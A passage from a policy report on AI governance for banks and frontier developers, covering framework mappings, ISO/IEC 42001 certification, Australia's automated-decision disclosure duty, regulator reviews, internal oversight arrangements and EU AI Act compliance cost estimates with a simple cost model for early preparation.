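| Records | 4.1.1 and 5.1.3 | Clause 7.5, A.6.2.8 | Measure 2.1 | Articles 11, 12, 18 and 26 |
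| Supplier contracts | 1.2 and 4.3 | A.10 | Govern 6, Manage 3 | Article 25 |
| Incident plan | 3.4 | Clause 10.2, A.8.4 | Manage 4.3 | Articles 26 and 73 |

Rules matched in this table deal with the same subject, but meeting one does not necessarily satisfy the other. Ozkaya (2026), a consultant, describes a similar published mapping as a conceptual aid to planning. NIST based its own comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 on the final draft of the standard, so the bank should check it against the published text.

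The mapping is most useful for finding gaps. A bank that follows only the NIST framework will have considered harm to the public but may not have prepared the EU's technical documentation. A bank that starts from the EU's high-risk duties may have no inventory of the 48 normal-risk uses, and therefore no way to notice if one becomes riskier.

### What certification does not prove

An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST doesn't certify anyone against its framework. The certificate is evidence that the company has policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits, and that the auditor found them working in the samples it checked.

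The certificate doesn't prove that the loan score is accurate or fair. The standard requires a process for assessing risk but sets no maximum error rate or bias test, so a bank could carefully follow a process that approves a bad model. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. When a supplier offers one, the bank should ask which products and offices it covers and which Annex A controls the supplier left out.

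An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. The standard isn't one of the EU's harmonised standards, so following it creates no legal presumption that a high-risk system complies. A certificate also provides little evidence of recent practice, because auditors normally visit once a year and check samples. APRA considers such methods badly suited to models that change or get worse over time.

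Certification can still be worth having, especially for a small supplier that would otherwise answer the same questions from every customer. If a supplier is certified, the bank can ask fewer questions about its procedures but should ask just as many about the product.

### Australia's disclosure duty for automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, regardless of what happens to the frontier bill. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision is likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

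The privacy policy then has to list three things, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* sets out:

- the kinds of personal information the programs use
- the kinds of decisions the programs make alone
- the kinds of decisions where a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision

For the loan score, the bank might write that it uses applicants' income, debts, repayment history and account transactions in a program that approves some personal loans by itself, and that lending officers use the program's score when they decide on the rest. The bank can write this sentence only if it knows how the score works and what the officers do with it.

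Deciding which of the other 59 uses to include is harder. A fraud detector that freezes accounts almost certainly qualifies, while software that only sorts documents into folders probably doesn't. The call summariser is less clear, because a summary that leaves out a customer's illness could lead an officer to refuse hardship relief. The bank should probably disclose the summariser if officers rely on its summaries instead of the calls.

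The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), consulted on such questions in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* reports that the regulator promised guidance by September, about three months before the duty starts.

Gilbert + Tobin note that the duty covers any decision made after it starts, even if the bank collected the information or began using the program years earlier. Firms that applied new policies only to new models, like the insurer in ASIC's review, will therefore have to revisit their older models.

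An organisation can meet this duty and still leave customers uninformed. Another insurer in that review used an outside AI model to index claim documents containing sensitive information. It chose not to tell customers specifically, because its privacy policy already mentioned sharing data with third parties. But few people read a privacy policy before applying for a loan. Although the new duty doesn't require it, a bank that wants customers to understand its decisions should also mention the loan score on the application form and in any refusal, with a phone number for challenging the result.

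### How far organisations have got

ASIC's 2024 review found that AI use was growing faster than governance. Of the 624 uses it examined, 57% were less than two years old or still in development. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation but 22% of those in development.

About half of the 23 firms ASIC reviewed had updated their risk management for AI. Twelve had AI policies that mentioned fairness or something similar, and ten had a policy on telling customers about AI. None appeared to have specific arrangements for customers to contest a result.

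| AI use | AI governance | Firms | ASIC's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Immature | 2 | Greatest risk |
| Significant | Mature | 8 | Managed risk |
| Limited | Immature | 9 | Low risk for now |
| Limited | Mature | 4 | Least risk |

Only two firms were in real trouble, and both were fairly small. ASIC was more worried about what would happen as firms expanded their use of AI. Fourteen planned to do so, and only one of them appeared to have improved its governance first. The other 13 were improving it at the same time or planning to. ASIC told firms not to wait for new laws, which turned out to be good advice because the mandatory guardrails it supported were never introduced.

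The gap does seem to have opened. In late 2025 APRA examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds. It published its findings on 30 April 2026 and called for a "step-change" (APRA, 2026). All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in areas such as loan processing and claims. Most recognised that existing rules covered AI risk, but few had put working controls in place. Few monitored their models continuously, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to check them.

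The two reviews aren't directly comparable. APRA doesn't say how many firms it reviewed, and it focuses mainly on whether firms are sound, whereas ASIC looked at harm to consumers. Still, the firms with the most money and staff were struggling in late 2025, so a typical mid-sized bank probably hadn't finished building its governance structure.

According to Mondaq, ASIC's letter on cyber threats was dated 8 May 2026. In August, ASIC (2026) published a corporate plan that includes monitoring whether banks' growing use of AI harms consumers. *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* (iTnews) reports that this work will concentrate on emerging uses. A September report by the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney also found AI governance lagging in financial services (Martin, 2026, *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance*).

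Evidence from outside finance is thinner. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. The survey placed 12% of organisations in its "leading" category. The figures are self-reported, and the Centre gives no sample size. The true gap is probably at least as wide, because survey respondents rarely understate how well they behave.

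### What a frontier developer needs in addition

A frontier developer needs three arrangements in addition to these, because its products can harm people far beyond its own customers, sometimes before the products are released to any customers. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre already recommends that developers of general-purpose models test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with weapons, and build in ways to pause a system or restrict its tools. Someone must also have the authority to act on the test results.

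First, the safety framework needs an owner, an executive who keeps a list of every promise in it, the team responsible for each promise, and the latest evidence that the team is keeping it. Under the American state laws, a forgotten promise can lead to a penalty. A monthly check against such a list might have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters within weeks.

The person who authorises a release shouldn't run the product or report to whoever does, because a product head has a launch date to meet and possibly a bonus that depends on it. The person authorising the release should see the full test results and any disagreement from outside evaluators, and be able to delay the launch or limit who gets access. The chief executive usually controls both people, which weakens this separation. Requiring the chief executive to put any decision to overrule a refusal in writing, and to send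 the board a copy, will make a bad decision harder to hide and easier to investigate later, though it won't prevent one.

Finally, the developer has to supervise its own use of its models. A bank rarely faces this problem because it mostly uses products that others have already released. A frontier developer should treat the start of internal use as a release, with its own tests and approval, and do the same for any training run that gives the model internet access. An approval process that began at the public launch would have started too late to prevent the Medicare breach.

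Each internal agent should also have its own login. APRA found that banks hadn't yet adapted their access controls to AI agents, and the problem is likely to be more serious at a company where agents do much of the research. A team outside research should review the agents' logs and be able to suspend them. If the researchers control suspensions, they will have to choose between safety and their own deadlines every time an agent does something odd.

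## What early preparation costs and when it pays

Published estimates of the cost of making one high-risk system comply with the EU's AI Act range from about €6,000 to €600,000, mostly because they include different things. There is much less evidence on whether a company saves money by doing the work early.

### The Commission's estimate

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that a developer would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for each high-risk system, based on an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission used the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the estimated hours a rule's tasks take by an average wage.

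The Commission first estimated €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users, €10,780 in total. It then took off about a third, because companies would do some of this work without a law. It also left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because it assumed any sensible company already makes sure its product works. If an outside body has to review the documents, that adds €3,000 to €7,500. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, about a tenth of one employee's time.

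These figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies. They are probably too low, because the researchers valued staff time at €32 an hour, and most of the experts at their workshop said this was too little for people who work on AI. The researchers also estimated that a full outside assessment costs €23,000 per system, or €16,800 if the product already needs an assessment under other EU law.

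### The quality management system

The biggest disagreement is about the quality management system, the written procedures that every developer of a high-risk system must have. The study estimated the costs for a firm with 100 employees and one product.

| Item | Firm with no system | Firm with an existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,000–160,000 | €5,280 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
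| Preparing evidence for an outside auditor | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| First outside audit | Up to €65,100 | Up to €65,100 |
| Information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 if it has none |
| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Documentation for the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of that documentation | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| Yearly outside audit | Up to €9,000 | Up to €9,000 |

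CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The one-off items in the first column add up to almost exactly these two figures, if the lower figure excludes the security audit. So the price usually quoted for a quality management system seems to also include a security system, several outside audits and the paperwork for one product.

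The developer of a CV sorter assesses its own compliance, so it doesn't need the outside audits. If it starts with no quality management system and doesn't build a separate security system, its costs come to roughly €92,000 to €192,000 by the study's figures. If it already has a quality management system, they come to about €16,000 to €36,000.

These estimates come largely from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who based them on medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered them the most realistic. The study assumed €1,550 a day for an audit, but BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the AI Act. At that rate, an audit that the study priced at €65,100 would cost about €100,000.

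The Commission left the cost of a new quality management system out of its estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting the cost would be "misleading". Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, did count it. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices but doubtful for a young software firm that has never sold a regulated product. The final act lets smaller companies use a simpler system, which should reduce the cost, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

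### The critics' figures

The Center for Data Innovation estimated that the act would cost a total of over €30 billion by 2025. CEPS thinks it reached that figure by applying the study's maximum compliance cost, about 17% of the price of a system, to all investment in AI. But the researchers had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that many companies already did part of the compliance work. The Commission's own estimate for high-risk systems was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

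Business groups gave higher figures for individual firms when they campaigned for a delay in March 2026. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* puts the initial cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €319,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that. It also cites a study for the German AI Association that put the initial cost at €600,000.

At least half of the €600,000 figure is a yearly cost rather than an initial one. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) breaks the figure down into €300,000 of annual operating costs, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. A company that assesses itself doesn't need the certification.

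Cost estimates based on hours and wages leave out the loss when a company abandons a project. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, gives the example of a factory where animals kept triggering the safety barriers and shutting down production at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. This is one anecdote from a lobbyist, though, and most AI in machinery has since moved from the AI Act to machinery law.

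Another range in circulation is €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, credits it to the Commission but names no document, and it doesn't match the Commission's main estimates from 2021 and 2025. Until someone identifies the source, companies shouldn't use it in a budget.

Sellers' estimates also need checking. In Jori's budget for a five-person start-up with a hiring or credit-scoring system, the five largest preparation items total €37,000 to €75,000. Up to €20,000 of that is for an outside conformity assessment, which the act doesn't require for either use.

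### Small firms and large ones

A cost of €6,500 is about 4% of the annual value added of an average small or medium-sized European firm, which the Commission puts at €174,000. For an average large company, it is about 0.01%.

Large firms can also spread the cost of a quality management system over more products. At the top of the study's range, a firm with one product pays about €330,000. Each further product adds at most €37,500 for documentation and review, so a firm with ten products would pay about €67,000 per product. Small firms therefore have more reason to avoid building a system they may not need, but more to lose if they have to hire consultants at the last minute.

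### What companies report

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which supported the proposal to delay the high-risk duties, includes a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the AI Act early. The Commission received 44 replies in September 2025, about half from companies with more than 750 employees. It admits that other evidence on compliance costs is limited.

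A fifth of respondents expected the lack of harmonised standards to increase their costs by over 80%, about 13% expected an increase of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34% from these answers and concluded that delaying the duties until standards were ready would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year.

The 34% average seems to count every company that gave no figure as expecting no increase. The same method gives about 57% if only the companies that gave a figure are included. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies took part in this question, so neither average is very reliable.

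In the same survey, about 36% of respondents put the extra cost of the duty to train staff in AI at up to €10,000 a year, while 8% put it above €100,000. These are companies' own estimates, not audited spending. The 2026 figures from business groups mostly reuse older studies, and there still seems to be no good public survey of what companies have spent on high-risk systems.

### Does early work avoid a costly overhaul?

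There is little evidence that building controls early is much cheaper than adding them later. People who sell compliance services often make this claim, and it is plausible.

The strongest figures in favour of early preparation are the study's estimates for quality management. Upgrading an existing system costs €5,280, or 3–7% of the cost of building a new one, so most of the earlier work seems to remain usable under a new law. BSI also considers the maturity of a company's system when deciding how many days an assessment needs. But a company with an existing system has already paid to build it. The figures therefore show that early work keeps its value, but not that building the same system later would cost more.

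The Commission's staff document argues that the delay would avoid "costly retroactive adjustments", because a company that builds before the standards exist may have to rebuild afterwards. It gives no separate estimate of their cost.

Data protection law provides some evidence on the cost of preparing, but little on timing. The impact assessment cites a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms spent over €10,000 on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the first year, including 16% that spent over €50,000. It also cites DataGrail, a seller of privacy software, which reported that the average organisation spent 2,000 to 4,000 hours in meetings alone. Neither figure compares firms that started early with similar firms that started late.

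Experience in banking suggests that old systems can be very hard to change. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told the largest banks to improve how they collect and combine data on their risks by January 2016. In 2023 it found that only two of 31 banks fully complied. Fragmented computer systems were a major reason the others did not. These findings are evidence of delay and difficulty, but they don't measure what the banks would have saved by designing their systems differently in the first place.

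Software engineers have studied the question most directly, and they disagree. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote in 2001 that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during design, though closer to five times for small, non-critical systems. Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the idea on 171 software projects in 2017 and found no evidence that problems consistently became harder to fix the longer they remained. Both papers covered software defects, so their findings may not apply to missing legal controls.

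Some controls, however, can't be added later. If the developer of the CV sorter never recorded where its training data came from, and the engineer who collected it has left, there may be no way to find out. An employer can't recreate logs it didn't keep. For these controls, the argument for starting early is much better than a general claim about overhauls.

### A simple model

A company can compare the two choices with four numbers:

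- E is the cost of building a control now.
- L is the cost of building it later, under a deadline.
- p is the chance that a rule will require it.
- r is the share of the early work that will still fit the final rule.

If the company waits, it expects to pay p × L. If it builds now, it pays E for certain, and if the rule arrives it also has to redo the part that doesn't fit, which adds p × (1 − r) × L. Building early is therefore cheaper when:

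E < p × r × L

Take the invented values E = 60, L = 100 and r = 0.9. If p is 0.8, the right-hand side is 72, so building early pays. If p is 0.5, it is 45, and waiting is cheaper. The two options break even when p is about 0.67.

If building later costs no more than building now, early work can't save money on compliance, since p and r can't exceed 1. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.9, building later has to cost at least 39% more than building now for early work to break even. The evidence on overhauls is weak, so a company should be able to explain where that extra cost would come from. It might need consultants, for example, or have to retrain a model that customers already use.

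But many controls are useful whether or not a law requires them. Adding a benefit B gives:

E < p × r × L + B

In the example with p at 0.5, building early is worthwhile if those other benefits are worth more than 15. For the bank, testing supplier updates could prevent a bad batch of loan decisions, which existing law already punishes. Mills adds that documentation can help a supplier win customers who check how it manages AI, but gives no evidence of how much extra business it brings. A company should count these benefits only if it would use the control, since a risk register that nobody reads has no value until the law takes effect.

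Several laws may also require the same control, though only those in countries where the company does business count. If three such laws each have a 50% chance of requiring it, and the chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. The right-hand side then rises to about 79, well above the cost of 60. The real chance is probably lower than 87.5%, because governments copy each other and respond to the same lobbying.

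The company can also build in stages. Suppose an inventory and test data cost 20 and the rest of the control costs 40. The company needs the first stage to finish the second without rushing. With p at 0.5, it pays 20 now and, if the rule is adopted, 40 more plus 2 for corrections. The expected total is 41, compared with 50 for waiting and 65 for building everything now. Staging only works if legislators leave enough time between the final text and the deadline.

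### What to build first

Good candidates for early work appear in nearly every regime, are useful without a law, or are impossible to recreate later.

| Control | Where it recurs | Build now | Wait for final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and named roles | Needed in practice under every regime | Register, owners, power to stop a system | Legal category of borderline systems |
| Risk assessment | EU, South Korea, US frontier laws, both Australian plans | Who could be harmed, how badly and what to do about it | Official templates |
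| Testing and monitoring | EU, US frontier laws, Australia's 2024 plan | Pass marks, basic tests for each group, live monitoring | Formal bias tests in EU standards |
| Records | EU, South Korea, US frontier laws, Australia's 2024 plan | Data sources, model versions, test results, decisions | Layout of the official technical file |
| Incident process | EU, California, New York, Australia's frontier plan | Contact on call, preserved logs, draft first report | Australia's definition and deadline |
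| Independent evaluation | EU code, Illinois, Australia's frontier plan | Evidence an outsider could check | Hiring an evaluator for Australia |
| Conformity paperwork | EU, Australia's 2024 plan | Only the underlying records | Declarations and registration forms |

Records should come first because they are easy to keep and often impossible to replace. Companies can also safely assign risk roles early. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the four roles that the code sets for frontier developers: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It compares these roles with good practice in other safety-critical industries, so a company that assigns them before it knows every detail of the law is unlikely to waste its effort.

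The developer of the CV sorter should do formal bias testing in two stages. It can compare selection rates now, because discrimination law already applies to its customers, but it should wait to buy an expensive testing product until the standard that the product claims to meet has been published. It should also wait to build an Australian reporting system until the deadline is known, since a template with the deadline left blank costs almost nothing to prepare in the meantime.

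Frontier developers already have binding duties in the EU and California, so they must adopt most of these controls anyway (p is 1). They can sensibly postpone anything specific to Australia, such as the format of a report to a regulator that doesn't exist yet.

### The case for waiting

The delays and reversals of 2025 and 2026 are the best argument for waiting. The EU postponed its duties for AI used in hiring and credit by 16 months, Colorado postponed its act, and Australia dropped its ten guardrails.

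A company that was ready by the EU's original date spent money earlier than it had to. If it spent €100,000 and its cost of capital was 8% a year, spending the money 16 months early cost about €11,000. Running the controls for those 16 months may have cost much more, about €95,000 at the €71,400 a year that CEPS estimated for maintaining a quality management system. Some of that spending may have improved the product, and the company could have put off any outside audits, but the extra cost would still be significant for a small firm.

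Waiting can also make preparation cheaper, because governments publish free templates and guidance, standards bodies settle which tests to use, and legislators sometimes exempt products already on the market. In the Commission's survey, 75% of respondents named unclear requirements and lack of guidance as a challenge. These companies had volunteered to prepare early, so other companies probably find this at least as hard.

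But the reversals had different effects in Australia and the EU. Australia dropped the expected duties for most organisations, so a company that built a conformity assessment process purely for the 2024 plan has gained no legal benefit from it. The EU mostly changed the date, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted of the original proposal. Work done in 2025 to prepare a CV sorter therefore still fits the rules, although a maker of AI for machinery may have to redo some of its work under another law.

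Waiting to prepare is also risky because some parts of a law can take effect on time even when others are delayed. A bank that stopped all its AI Act work when it heard about the delay could have missed the chatbot disclosure duty, which *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported still applied from August.

Consumer groups and others warned the Commission that delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The model supports this warning, because each postponement gives companies a reason to lower p and wait for the next one. Waiting may be sensible for each company, but it leaves more of them unprepared when a deadline does hold.

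A company that waits should therefore set a latest start date. If the developer of the CV sorter needs nine months to finish its controls, it has to start by 2 March 2027 to be ready for 2 December, even if the EU still has no standard on bias.
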